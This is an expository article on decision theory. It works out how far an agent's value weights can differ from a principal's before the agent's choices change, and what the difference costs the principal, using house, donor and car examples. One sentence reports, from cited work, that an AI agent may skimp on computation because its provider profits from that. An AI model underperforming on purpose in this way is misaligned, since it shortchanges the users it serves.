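# How far an agent's value weights can differ from its principal's and still yield the same decisions

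## Principals, agents and value weights

An agent makes decisions on behalf of a person or body, called the principal. For example, a doctor decides for a patient, a manager for shareholders, and a piece of software for its user. Most such decisions trade one good against another, such as safety against cost, and the two parties seldom give those goods exactly the same relative importance. Decision theorists represent this importance with numbers called value weights. A difference in weights may not matter, since two people who weigh cost and safety differently can still prefer the same car, but it can also matter a great deal. Decision theorists study how large the difference can be without changing the decision, and how much worse off a larger one leaves the principal. These become questions for game theory too when the principal and the agent can respond to each other.

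### The usual problem and a different one

Economists began studying delegation mainly because they worried that the agent wouldn't try hard enough. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) set up the standard case. The agent picks an act, the payoff depends partly on that act and partly on chance, and the principal pays a fee that can depend only on the payoff. If the fee could depend on the act, the principal could reward only the right act, and the theory would be much less interesting.

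Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two kinds, hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does. A patient can't check how diligent the physician was, and a landlord who can't watch a tenant farmer work may prefer taking a share of the crop to paying a wage. Economists often call this moral hazard. The term comes from fire insurance, which weakens the owner's incentive to be careful. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but can't tell whether it was the right one, because the agent knows something the principal doesn't. The managers of a factory in a planned economy, for example, know its capacity and have good reason to understate it. The standard remedy in both cases is to make the agent's pay depend on what the principal can observe.

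Arrow also noticed that the remedy of tying pay to outcomes fits physicians badly, although they are one of the theory's best examples. A physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, and professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that incentives are supposed to provide.

Suppose ethics and reputation work so well that the doctor is tireless and hides nothing, and suppose the doctor earns the same whatever happens. The doctor may still choose the wrong treatment for a particular patient by putting more weight on length of life, and less on comfort, than the patient does. More effort would only make the doctor carry out the wrong choice more thoroughly. This is the form of the problem in which the size of a difference in weights matters.

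*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) comes close to modelling agents whose value weights differ from their principal's. Its agents care about their organisation's mission but may disagree about what it should be, as doctors may about how to treat the ill or teachers about the curriculum. In the basic model, though, disagreement affects how hard agents work. An agent gets a personal benefit when the project succeeds, and a larger one when its mission suits them, so a badly matched agent needs a bigger bonus and typically still works less hard. The basic model doesn't cover agents who work just as hard but choose a different option because their weights differ.

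Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted the same vocabulary. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats giving AI systems the right objectives as a principal–agent problem. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe two forms of this problem. An AI agent may skimp on computation because its provider profits from that. It may also do its best and still go wrong because the user could not fully communicate the goal or the system inherited conflicting goals from several sources.

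### Attributes, weights and ranges

To say anything exact about weights, one needs a formula that uses them. An attribute is one good or harm on which every option has a score, and the option set is the list of options open to whoever decides. The additive value function gives option $a$ the value

$$v(a) = \sum_j w_j\, v_j(a),$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the option's score on attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that attribute. Score each option on each attribute, multiply by the weights, add up, and take the highest total.

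Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, works through a buyer's choice among five houses. On each attribute, the worst level in the set scores 0 and the best scores 100. The scores in between reflect strength of preference. For example, moving from the outer zone C to the middle zone B gives this buyer 70% of the satisfaction of moving from C to the central zone A.

| | Cost (£220,000 to £120,000) | Closeness (zone C to zone A) | Character (no to yes) | Size (500 to 700 sq ft) | Total |
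|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's weight | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| House 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| House 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173 |
| House 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145 |
| House 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| House 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 143 |

House 2 wins as a good all-rounder. The weights have to be read together with the column headings. The 0.85 means that a move from zone C to zone A is worth 85% as much to this buyer as a price cut from £220,000 to £120,000, not that closeness is 85% as important as money in general. Decision analysts call such a change from worst to best a swing, and the weight is the value of the swing. Morton gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important, which can't be answered until somebody says how much money and how many lives.

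*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what happens when people forget this, using a hypothetical car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the prices are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the most expensive car gets 0 and the cheapest gets 10, although they differ by only $200. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0 points against 4.1 and 3.0, even though it is no better than either rival on anything except price.

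The buyer chose a weight of 0.7 for price while thinking about car prices in general, which cover a much wider range than the prices of the cars on offer. If scores change linearly with the attribute, the correction is to multiply each weight by $r/R$, where $r$ is the attribute's range in the current option set and $R$ is the range the buyer had in mind, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In Monat's case the weight of price falls from 0.7 to 0.179, even though the buyer's values haven't changed. The most expensive car now wins, with 8.2 points against 2.4 and 1.8.

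People are bad at making this correction unaided. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observes that they readily call health more important than money without asking how much of either is at stake, and quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who called this "the most common critical mistake." In one survey Baron cites, people were willing to pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of road injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, asked people to weigh the attributes of job offers. When the gap between the best and worst holiday allowance doubled from 10 days to 20, the weight on holiday should have doubled relative to the weight on salary, but the weights people stated directly barely changed. Methods that made people compare a change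 in one attribute with a change in another came closer to the full correction but still fell short.

A principal's and an agent's weights can be meaningfully compared only when both sets refer to the same stated ranges. If both give safety 40% of the weight but have different ranges in mind, they may still disagree. Different ranges can also lead two people with the same values to state different weights.

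Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. If the house buyer's four weights double, every total doubles and the order of the houses stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, and analysts often rescale the weights to sum to 1 for convenience. Ross used a closely related fact about risky choices. If the principal's utility is a positive multiple of the agent's plus a constant, the agent always picks the act that the principal most wants. This condition, which Ross called similarity, is the simplest guarantee that delegation does no harm.

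### Beliefs and options can differ too

Ross's guarantee also assumes that the principal and agent hold the same beliefs about what each act will lead to. Ross states this assumption explicitly and concedes that better information is sometimes the whole reason for having an agent. If their beliefs can differ, a disagreement about what to do doesn't show that their values differ.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, distinguish the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values with the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options available to it. In one of their cases, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Always opening it gives her 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one of the amounts that the box does not hold. With Alice's values,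 he would leave the box shut whenever this clue made its expected content negative, and Alice would average 2.33. But opening is worth 4 more to Bob than to Alice half the time, and 3 less the other half. He therefore opens some boxes that he should leave shut and leaves shut some that he should open, and her average drops to 1.92. The difference in values lowers Alice's average by 0.42, slightly more than the 0.33 that Bob's information would have added.

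In another case, Alice and Bob share both beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two good boxes that Alice doesn't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the average gain is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. The difference comes entirely from which boxes are available to them, though an outsider who compared only the results might credit Bob with better judgement.

An agent may sincerely try to apply the principal's weights and get them wrong. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which studies AI agents making risky choices for people, separates true differences in preference from technical errors by the system and from the principal's inability to put preferences fully into words. An agent that has misunderstood the weights acts just like one that rejects them. Telling the two apart hardly matters for predicting a single choice, but it matters for fixing the problem,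 because clearer instructions can help only with a misunderstanding.

Sometimes different weights can't explain an agent's choice. House 5 matches House 2 on cost, closeness and size but lacks its character, so no set of positive weights puts House 5 first. An agent who buys it must believe something different about the houses, have found House 2 unavailable, care about something that isn't in the table, or have made a mistake.

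### Three meanings of "the same decisions"

Suppose the house buyer lives abroad and leaves the purchase to a sister. The sister scores every house as the buyer does, and her weights differ only on closeness, which counts 0.80 for her instead of 0.85. She buys House 2, as the buyer would have. But she ranks House 3 above House 1, by 145 points to 143.5, while the buyer ranks House 1 above House 3, by 148.5 to 145. So they make the same decision if that means choosing the same option, but not if it means ranking all the options the same way.

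For a single purchase, the ranking below first place doesn't matter as long as the options stay the same. But if House 2 sells to someone else, the sister buys House 3, while the buyer would have bought House 1. Other tasks require the full ranking, as when a committee orders scholarship applicants by merit.

House 3, the sister's choice, scores 3.5 points less than House 1 by the buyer's own weights, on a scale where a house with the best level of everything would score 265. This shortfall is the value loss, which measures how much worse the agent's choice is than the best available one, judged by the principal's weights. The two houses were a near-tie for the buyer, who might reasonably not mind the loss. This suggests a third meaning of "the same decision", in which the value loss only has to stay below a tolerance set by the principal. If the sister had given closeness a weight of only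 0.40, she would have bought House 3 even with House 2 on the market, at a loss of 28 points. Few principals who would accept a loss of 3.5 points would accept one that large.

How much the weights may differ depends heavily on which meaning is used. Barring exact ties, the same ranking guarantees the same choice, and the same choice guarantees a value loss of zero, so each meaning allows at least as much difference as the one before it. The weights that keep House 2 on top (its same-choice region) include all those that preserve the buyer's full ranking and many that don't. Herrmann and colleagues in effect adopt the third meaning, since they score each of an agent's errors by how much value the principal loses, rather than just counting the errors.

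The third meaning also requires scores that reflect how strongly the principal prefers one level to another, because a value loss is a difference between totals. A choice or a ranking requires only that better options get higher totals. The overall size of the weights also affects a value loss, though it has no effect on a choice or a ranking. Doubling all the weights doubles every loss, so a tolerance of 5 points has no definite meaning until the scale is fixed.

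### Where the additive form fails

Adding up weighted scores only makes sense if the attributes don't interact. The technical condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the way someone trades off some attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite this condition as enough to ensure an additive form. In Morton's example of a violation, a buyer may want a park or a swimming pool nearby, but care much less about one after getting the other. Replacing both with one attribute, facilities for exercise, solves that problem.

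Other interactions are harder to remove. Health economists measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply length of life by a factor for its quality. They can't add the two, because a sum would give credit to excellent health that lasts no time, which is worth nothing. Two people can disagree about such a product in ways that no pair of additive weights captures, for instance over how bad it is to be blind.

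Absolute prohibitions pose a separate problem because the additive form is compensatory. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains that good performance on one criterion can make up for poor performance on another. Someone who thinks that no saving justifies a given level of danger rejects that trade-off. A very large weight on safety only approximates the prohibition, because a big enough saving would still outweigh the danger. The guide mentions methods built for such cases, and a simpler fix, which is to set an absolute minimum on a criterion and remove every option below it before weighing the rest. If the principal applies such a minimum and the agent doesn't, they are choosing from different option sets and may still choose differently even if their weights are identical.

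## Measuring the range of weights that lead to the same choice

When a principal and an agent choose from the same options and both add up weighted scores, simple arithmetic gives all the weights that lead to a particular choice. Suppose a donor lets a programme officer pick one of three projects. Project A scores 9 for health and 2 for education, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 2 and 9. If health has weight $w$ and education has the rest, $1-w$, the totals are

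$$A:\ 2+7w \qquad B:\ 6 \qquad C:\ 9-7w.$$

Project A ranks first when $w$ is above 4/7 (about 0.571), C ranks first when $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.429), and B ranks first in between. These three intervals are the projects' same-choice regions.

A donor who puts a weight of 0.7 on health prefers A. An officer with a weight of 0.95 also prefers A, despite hardly caring about education. An officer with a weight of 0.55 has weights closer to the donor's but picks B.

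A fourth project, D, scores 8 for health and 5 for education. Its total is $5+3w$, which beats C when $w$ is above 0.4 and A when $w$ is below 0.75. D comes first between those values.

| | Officer at 0.55 | Donor at 0.7 | Officer at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for A | 5.85 | 6.9 | 8.65 |
| Total for B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total for C | 5.15 | 4.1 | 2.35 |
| Total for D | 6.65 | 7.1 | 7.85 |
| Choice from A, B and C | B | A | A |
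| Choice from all four | D | D | A |

The officer at 0.55 now agrees with the donor and the officer at 0.95 no longer does, although nobody's weights have changed. So you can't use the distance between two people's weights to predict whether they will agree unless you also know their options.

### The shape of a same-choice region

Each comparison of two options cuts the space of possible weights in two. Option $a$ is at least as good as option $b$ when

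$$\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(v_j(a)-v_j(b)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0,$$

and the weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary, where the two options tie. With two attributes the boundary is a single point, such as 0.571. With three attributes the possible weights fill a triangle, and the boundary is a straight line across it. An option has to survive its comparison with every rival to come first, so its same-choice region is whatever remains after all the cuts.

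A region made this way has flat sides and is convex, meaning it has no dents. If two officers with different weights both choose A, so does any officer whose weights lie on the straight line between theirs. So if a principal finds that a few agents with extreme weights all make the same choice, the principal doesn't need to check agents whose weights are mixtures of theirs.

*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) gives general proofs of these facts, which specialists had long used without a clear source to cite. The regions include their boundaries and together cover all possible weights. Two regions that meet share a face, along which both options are best.

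Some options have no region. With D available, no weights put B first, even though B is still efficient, meaning that no other project matches or beats it on both attributes while beating it on at least one. A mixture of two-thirds D and one-third C would score 6 for health and 6.33 for education, so its total would be at least B's under any weights. That total is an average of D's and C's totals, and the two projects never both tie with B, so at least one of them always has a higher total than B. As with House 5, then, different weights can't explain an officer's choice of B, though B might appeal to someone who values balance between the two goods.

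### The smallest change that alters the choice

Barron and Schmidt (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models*, measured how far the weights must move before another option catches up. One of their two procedures starts from equal weights. The other, a least-squares procedure, starts from any weights the analyst likes. As Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida set it out in *Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions*, it takes the current weights $w_j$, the current best option $a$ and a rival $b$, and looks for the new weights $k_j$ that

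$$\text{minimise } \sum_j (k_j-w_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j k_j\bigl(v_j(b)-v_j(a)\bigr)=\Delta,\quad \sum_j k_j=1,\quad k_j\ge 0.$$

Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the nearest weights at which the rival ties with the current choice, and a positive $\Delta$ gives the nearest weights at which the rival leads by that amount. Repeating this for each rival gives the smallest change in weights that alters the choice.

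For the donor choosing among A, B and C, the nearest tie is at a health weight of 0.571, so 0.129 of the weight has to move from health to education to reach it. With D available, the nearest tie is at 0.75, only 0.05 away.

The procedure is more useful with more attributes, where the nearest rival may not be the runner-up. The house buyer of the previous section gave House 2 a total of 173, House 1 148.5 and House 3 145. Rescaled to sum to 1, the buyer's weights on cost, closeness, character and size are about 0.38, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.19. House 1 catches up at 0.25, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.20. House 3 has a lower total, but it catches up at 0.42, 0.29, 0.06 and 0.23, which is only about half as far away. As long as no weight reaches zero, the distance is

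$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}},$$

where $m$ is the best option's lead, $d_j$ is its advantage over the rival on attribute $j$, and $\bar d$ is the average of those advantages. Houses 2 and 3 are very different houses, so a small shift in the weights moves their totals a long way relative to each other. An agent is therefore more likely to be tempted by House 3 than the ranking suggests.

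The distance to a tie also depends on how it is measured. Nishizaki and colleagues describe two alternative measures due to the decision analyst Jeffrey Ringuest. The first minimises the sum of the changes, and would bring House 3 level by moving 0.07 of the weight from character to cost, leaving the other two weights unchanged. The second minimises the largest single change, and would move all four weights by about 0.04. Neither measure is correct in general, but knowing how agents tend to differ, for instance that they usually care too much about cost, gives the principal a reason to choose one over the other.

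Ringuest also proposed a test that doesn't use distances. It counts a choice as insensitive if changing it requires reversing the order of importance of two attributes. If A and C were the only projects on offer, the donor's choice of A would pass, because C ties with A only when the weight on health falls to 0.5, where education becomes as important as health. With B also on offer, the choice fails, because B overtakes A at 0.571, when health is still more important than education.

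Nishizaki and colleagues ask people for ranges instead of exact answers and check whether the same option stays best throughout. A donor who could only place the weight on health between 0.6 and 0.8 would still choose A from the first three projects. Once D was added, that range would no longer be narrow enough to determine the best project.

Any agent whose weights differ from the principal's by less than the smallest change that would alter the choice is guaranteed to choose the same option. But that figure measures only the distance to the nearest edge of the region. The officer at 0.95 is 0.25 away from the donor, almost twice the donor's safe distance when A, B and C are on offer. The officer still picks A because there is no boundary in that direction.

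### The share of weights that support an option

Another approach is to measure the whole region. Charnetski and Soland (1978), in *Multiple-attribute decision making with partial information*, considered people who can't put numbers on their weights but can say which attributes matter more. Each statement rules out part of the weight space, and their "comparative hypervolume criterion" compares the shares of the remaining space in which each option is best. If all values of $w$ are possible, A and C each have 43% of the space and B has 14%. If the donor says only that health matters at least as much as education, A has 86%, B has 14% and C has none.

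Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) developed this idea into a method called stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA). It describes the weights that would make each option best, instead of asking people for their weights and then computing the best option. It produces three results for each option.

An option's acceptability index is the share of possible weights under which it comes first. Its central weights are the average of those weights, and describe a typical supporter. The central weight on health is 0.79 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.21 for C. *Multicriteria Analysis with Unknown Preferences* (Gomes, Sant'Anna and Rangel, 2013) used the method to compare 23 shops in a clothing chain. The shop most likely to come first had a central weight of 0.54 on floor area, where less was better, so its typical supporter cared mainly about using little space.

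The confidence factor, used when scores are uncertain, is the probability that an option comes first when judged by its own central weights. Suppose A's health score is equally likely to be 7 or 11, instead of exactly 9. B's central weight on health becomes 0.61, and at that weight B beats A only if A's score is 7, so B's confidence factor is 50%. A principal and an agent who both have B's central weights might then choose differently if one of them has better information about A.

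With many attributes nobody can work out these shares by hand, so analysts estimate them by simulation. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes the procedure. To draw weights for $n$ attributes, the analyst picks $n-1$ random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, puts 0 at the front and 1 at the end, and uses the gaps as the weights. With three attributes, the numbers 0.62 and 0.25 give weights of 0.25, 0.37 and 0.38. The analyst then finds the best option under those weights, adds one to its count, and repeats the process with new weights. Dividing an option's count by the number of draws gives its acceptability index, and averaging the weights from the draws it won gives its central weights.

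Estimating an index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 9,604 draws, however many attributes there are. Estimating an option's central weights takes more, because only the draws in which that option ranks first count towards them. For an option like B, with a 14% share, the same precision takes about 67,000 draws.

Counting only first places can undervalue a compromise. B comes first under the smallest share of weights, but it comes second under all the others. A comes last under half of them. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to report how often each option takes each rank, partly because the original version could favour extreme options that lacked broad support.

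In delegation, the acceptability index of the principal's favourite option is the chance that an agent drawn at random from the assumed spread of weights would choose the same option. Even when the index is large, a small shift in the principal's weights can change the principal's choice. For example, a donor with a weight of 0.58 picks A, which is chosen across 43% of the weight space, but would switch to B after a shift of less than 0.01. The index also doesn't measure value loss, since an agent whose weights are just outside the region where A is chosen counts the same as one whose weights are far from it.

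### How the assumed spread changes the shares

The share of weight space that leads to a given choice depends on the probability distribution assumed over the weights. Charnetski and Soland (1979), in a sequel to *Multiple-attribute decision making with partial information*, explicitly assumed that all weights not ruled out were equally likely to be correct. According to *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023), this is still the common default when nothing is known about someone's preferences. Other assumptions that seem equally reasonable give quite different shares.

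| Assumed spread of weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every $w$ from 0 to 1 equally likely | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Two random numbers from 0 to 1, each divided by their sum | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Education scores doubled, then every $w$ equally likely | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| Centred on 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

The second row draws random weights in what may seem the obvious way, which produces more weights near the middle, where B wins. The third row changes only the units for education. As with the car prices in the previous section, the weight should change to compensate, but a computer drawing random weights doesn't make that correction. Tervonen warns that rescaling an attribute alters the acceptability indices for this reason, and that adding an option can also alter them if the analyst scores options on a scale from the worst available to the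 best.

Splitting one concern into several attributes has a similar effect. Tervonen and colleagues compared ten elevator systems for an office building on cost, floor area and four measures of passengers' time, which rose and fell together. If the computer had drawn all six weights freely, passengers' time would have received two-thirds of the weight on average, because it had four of the six attributes. The researchers therefore required weights of at least 0.1 on both cost and floor area.

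The last row of the table follows Jessop's *Using imprecise estimates for weights*, which replaces the even spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertain shares that add up to 1. Someone gives a best estimate and a plausible range for each weight, and narrower ranges concentrate the distribution more tightly around the estimates. This is closer to what a principal needs, because few principals choose an agent whose weights could be anything. The donor would do better to ask what weights officers usually have.

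Observed choices can also narrow the range of possible weights. An officer who is known to prefer B to C must put a weight above 0.429 on health. If every remaining value is equally likely, that officer has a 75% chance of picking A from the three projects. Arcidiacono and colleagues build the whole distribution of weights from such comparisons. They find a reference set of weights that fits what the person has said, and give other weights less probability the further they are from it.

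### The chance of disagreeing over a random pair

The smallest change and the share of weights both apply to a known set of options. A principal hiring an agent for future decisions may not know what the options will be. A useful measure in that case is how often the principal and agent would disagree about a randomly drawn pair of options.

Each party's weights can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate for each attribute. The difference between two options is also an arrow, whose coordinates are the first option's advantage on each attribute. The first option has the higher weighted total if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90°, and the second does if the angle is greater. So each party's choice switches at a line at right angles to their own weights.

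If the two parties' weights are at an angle $\theta$, their dividing lines cross at the same angle. The parties disagree only when the difference arrow falls between the two lines, in one of two opposite wedges that are each $\theta$ wide. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of this is

$$\frac{2\theta}{360^\circ}=\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

The result is the same for any number of attributes. Two sets of weights always lie in a common plane. Only the part of the difference between the two options that lies in that plane affects either party's choice, and that part is still equally likely to point in any direction. Computer scientists use the same fact when they study how a machine learns to sort points into two classes. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023), for example, derives it from the symmetry of the sphere.

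Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are 21.8° away from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so two people with those weights would disagree about 12% of pairs. The figure is this low partly because, with two attributes, half of all directions represent pairs in which one option is better on both, and people with positive weights always agree about those. The two people would disagree about 24% of the pairs that involve a trade-off.

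The assumption that all directions are equally likely is strong, but it is possible to relax it. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) shows that a whole family of uneven spreads, including the bell-shaped ones in which attributes vary by different amounts or move together, reduces to the even case after rescaling. The rule then holds for the angle measured on the new scales, which is given by

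$$\cos\theta=\frac{w^\top\Sigma u}{\sqrt{(w^\top\Sigma w)(u^\top\Sigma u)}},$$

where $w$ and $u$ are the two parties' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much each attribute varies and how closely they move together. If options typically differ twice as much on health as on education, the 12% falls to 8%. If gains in health usually come with losses in education, with a correlation of −0.8, it rises to 28%. An agent who handles routine cases with an obvious answer will thus appear better aligned than one with the same weights who handles only the difficult ones.

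The rate of disagreement over pairs doesn't show which pairs will matter. The donor disagrees with each officer about only one of the six pairs of projects. The officer at 0.55 ranks A and B differently from the donor, and the officer at 0.95 ranks A and D differently. While D is unavailable, the disagreement over A and B determines the outcome. Once D becomes available, the donor and the officer at 0.55 both prefer it to A and B, so their disagreement no longer affects the choice.

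### Agreement over many decisions

Even if two parties rarely disagree, they are unlikely to agree on every one of many choices. At an angle of 10°, roughly the gap between weights of 0.7 and 0.6 on health, they disagree on about 5.6% of random pairs. The chance that they agree on all of 20 independent pairs is $(1-10/180)^{20}$, or about 32%, and on average the first disagreement comes at the 18th pair. For a 95% chance of agreeing on all 20, the angle would have to be under half a degree. If one party's weight on health is 0.7, the other's would have to be within about 0.005 of it.

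To match the principal in several decisions, an agent's weights must lie in the principal's region for every one of them. Each added decision can only shrink the overlap between these regions or leave it unchanged. Suppose the donor chooses once from A, B and C and once from all four projects. The first decision requires a weight on health above 0.571, and the second requires one between 0.4 and 0.75. Only an officer whose weight on health is between 0.571 and 0.75 makes the donor's choice both times, so neither of the original officers does.

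Adding an option to a single decision, by contrast, can make agreement easier. If a project scoring 10 on both attributes became available, everyone would choose it, whatever their weights. A new option can shrink the existing options' regions but never enlarge them. However, the principal may switch to the new option, and its region may be larger than that of the principal's previous choice.

The shared region shrinks at a known rate when each decision is a choice between a random pair of options. With two attributes and 20 pairs, the range of directions that agree with the principal about every pair is about 17° wide on average, counting both sides of the principal's direction. With 200 pairs it is under 2°. *On the Number of Faces and Radii of Cells* (2021) covers the general case. After $M$ random cuts in $d$ dimensions, some weights about $d/M$ apart are still not separated by any cut,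 and the paper proves an upper limit on this distance that is larger only by logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of attributes therefore roughly doubles the number of decisions needed to determine the weights equally precisely.

*One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) proves that a large enough set of random cuts will very likely make every pair of weight vectors more than a chosen distance apart disagree, with the number of disagreements at least proportional to that distance and to the number of cuts. So a long enough run of varied decisions exposes almost any difference in weights. When the weights are very close, the decisions that expose the difference are near-ties, in which the principal has little to lose.

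## What a difference in weights costs the principal

Two people can choose different options and each be almost as happy with the other's. Suppose the donor from the previous section can divide a budget between health and education in very small steps. An officer with a weight of 0.69 on health would divide it slightly differently from a donor with a weight of 0.70, but the donor would lose very little. How much the principal loses from a wrong choice depends on which options lie near the best one, and on how much of one good the agent must give up there to get more of the other.

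### The cosine rule

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, works through a case in which each option has scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ on two attributes, both between 0 and 1, and the efficient options lie on the quarter circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$. For example, one efficient option scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, and another scores 0.71 on both.

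Draw each party's weights as an arrow, as before, and draw each option as an arrow with its scores as coordinates. An option's weighted total is the length of the weights arrow, times the length of the option arrow, times the cosine of the angle between them. Every option on the arc has an arrow of length 1, so only the angle matters, and the agent picks the option that points in the same direction as the agent's own weights. If the principal's weights $w$ are at an angle $\theta$ to the agent's, that option is worth $|w|\cos\theta$ to the principal, while the best option is worth $|w|$. The share of the best possible value that the principal keeps is therefore

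$$\frac{|w|\cos\theta}{|w|}=\cos\theta.$$

In McClelland's example, the principal gives two attributes weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The best option scores 0.95 and 0.32 on them, for a weighted total of 0.79. An agent with equal weights, whose weight vector is 26.6° from the principal's, picks the option that scores 0.71 on both attributes. That option is worth 0.71 to the principal, about 90% of the best total. An agent with the two weights swapped is 53.1° away and picks the option that scores 0.32 and 0.95, which is worth 0.47 to the principal, or 60% of the best total.

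The rule works for any number of attributes, as long as the efficient options form part of a sphere centred on the point where every score is zero.

### The flat maximum

For small angles, $\cos\theta$ is very close to $1-\theta^2/2$, with $\theta$ in radians. Doubling the angle therefore roughly quadruples the loss, though it only doubles the chance of disagreeing over a random pair of options.

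| Angle between weights | Random pairs on which the parties disagree | Value lost on the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 40° | 22.2% | 23.4% |

A tiny step along the arc to either side of the principal's best point leaves the principal almost no worse off, because moving along the arc there trades one attribute for the other at exactly the rate the principal would accept. Further steps do more harm because the rate keeps getting worse.

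Decision theorists call this a flat maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remark that people had rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times. In one of their examples, someone has to say which of two objects is brighter, and earns a cent for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best rule is to name the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds one half. Suppose the person uses some other cutoff, $p$, and that all probabilities come up equally often. Average earnings are then

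$$\tfrac34-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

cents. A cutoff of one quarter is badly wrong, but it reduces earnings by only about 8%. Even someone who picked a new cutoff at random for every judgement would lose less than 12%.

This was bad news for experimenters, who had hoped that payments would make people respond precisely. Winterfeldt and Edwards also found it reassuring, since it helps explain how the world keeps going when so many decisions are poor. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that if several models perform about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. A principal might likewise prefer a fast or inexpensive agent to one whose weights are a few degrees closer to its own.

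Percentages can make a maximum look flatter than it is, though. Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that if the best possible judge is right 60% of the time, someone who tosses a coin still earns five-sixths as much. They suggest measuring losses against the gap between the best performance and the coin toss. On McClelland's arc, an option picked at random is worth 0.64 to the principal on average, if every point on the arc is equally likely. The principal's own choice improves on that by 0.15, and the equal-weights agent's choice by only 0.07. Measured this way, the agent loses more than half of the possible gain over a random pick, instead of 10% of the total value. The agent with reversed weights does worse than a random pick. The loss still grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small.

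The stakes matter too. As Winterfeldt and Edwards note, 1% of a billion-dollar decision is still $10 million.

### Gentle and sharp trade-offs

Real options need not lie on a circle. McClelland therefore considers a whole family of frontiers, meaning curves of efficient options, given by

$$x_1^a+x_2^a=1.$$

When the exponent $a$ is 1, the frontier is a straight line, and each point gained on one attribute means losing a point on the other. When it is 2, the frontier is the circular arc. Larger exponents make the trade-off gentler. At $a=8$, one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so choosing it gives up little of either. McClelland expects most practical problems to have an exponent between 1 and 8.

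An agent with weight $\hat w$ on the first attribute moves along the frontier until its exchange rate matches the ratio of the agent's weights. At that point

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2}=\left(\frac{\hat w}{1-\hat w}\right)^{1/(a-1)}.$$

Suppose the agent cares three times as much about the first attribute as about the second. On the circle, the option it chooses scores three times as high on the first attribute as on the second. At $a=8$ the exponent is one-seventh, and the chosen option scores only 1.17 times as high on the first. At $a=1.1$ the exponent is 10, so the ratio is 59,049 to 1 and the agent gives up almost all of the second attribute.

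McClelland's Theorem 2 uses these choices to calculate what the principal keeps. If $w$ is the principal's weight on the first attribute, and $x_1(\hat w)$ and $x_2(\hat w)$ are the scores of the option that an agent with weight $\hat w$ picks, the share is

$$\frac{w\,x_1(\hat w)+(1-w)\,x_2(\hat w)}{w\,x_1(w)+(1-w)\,x_2(w)},\qquad x_1(w)=\left[1+\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{a/(a-1)}\right]^{-1/a}.$$

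For a principal with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it gives the following results.

| Agent's weights | Gentle trade-off ($a=8$) | Circular arc ($a=2$) | Sharp trade-off ($a=1.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 99.7% | 98.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 98% | 89% | 71% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 92% | 60% | 33% |
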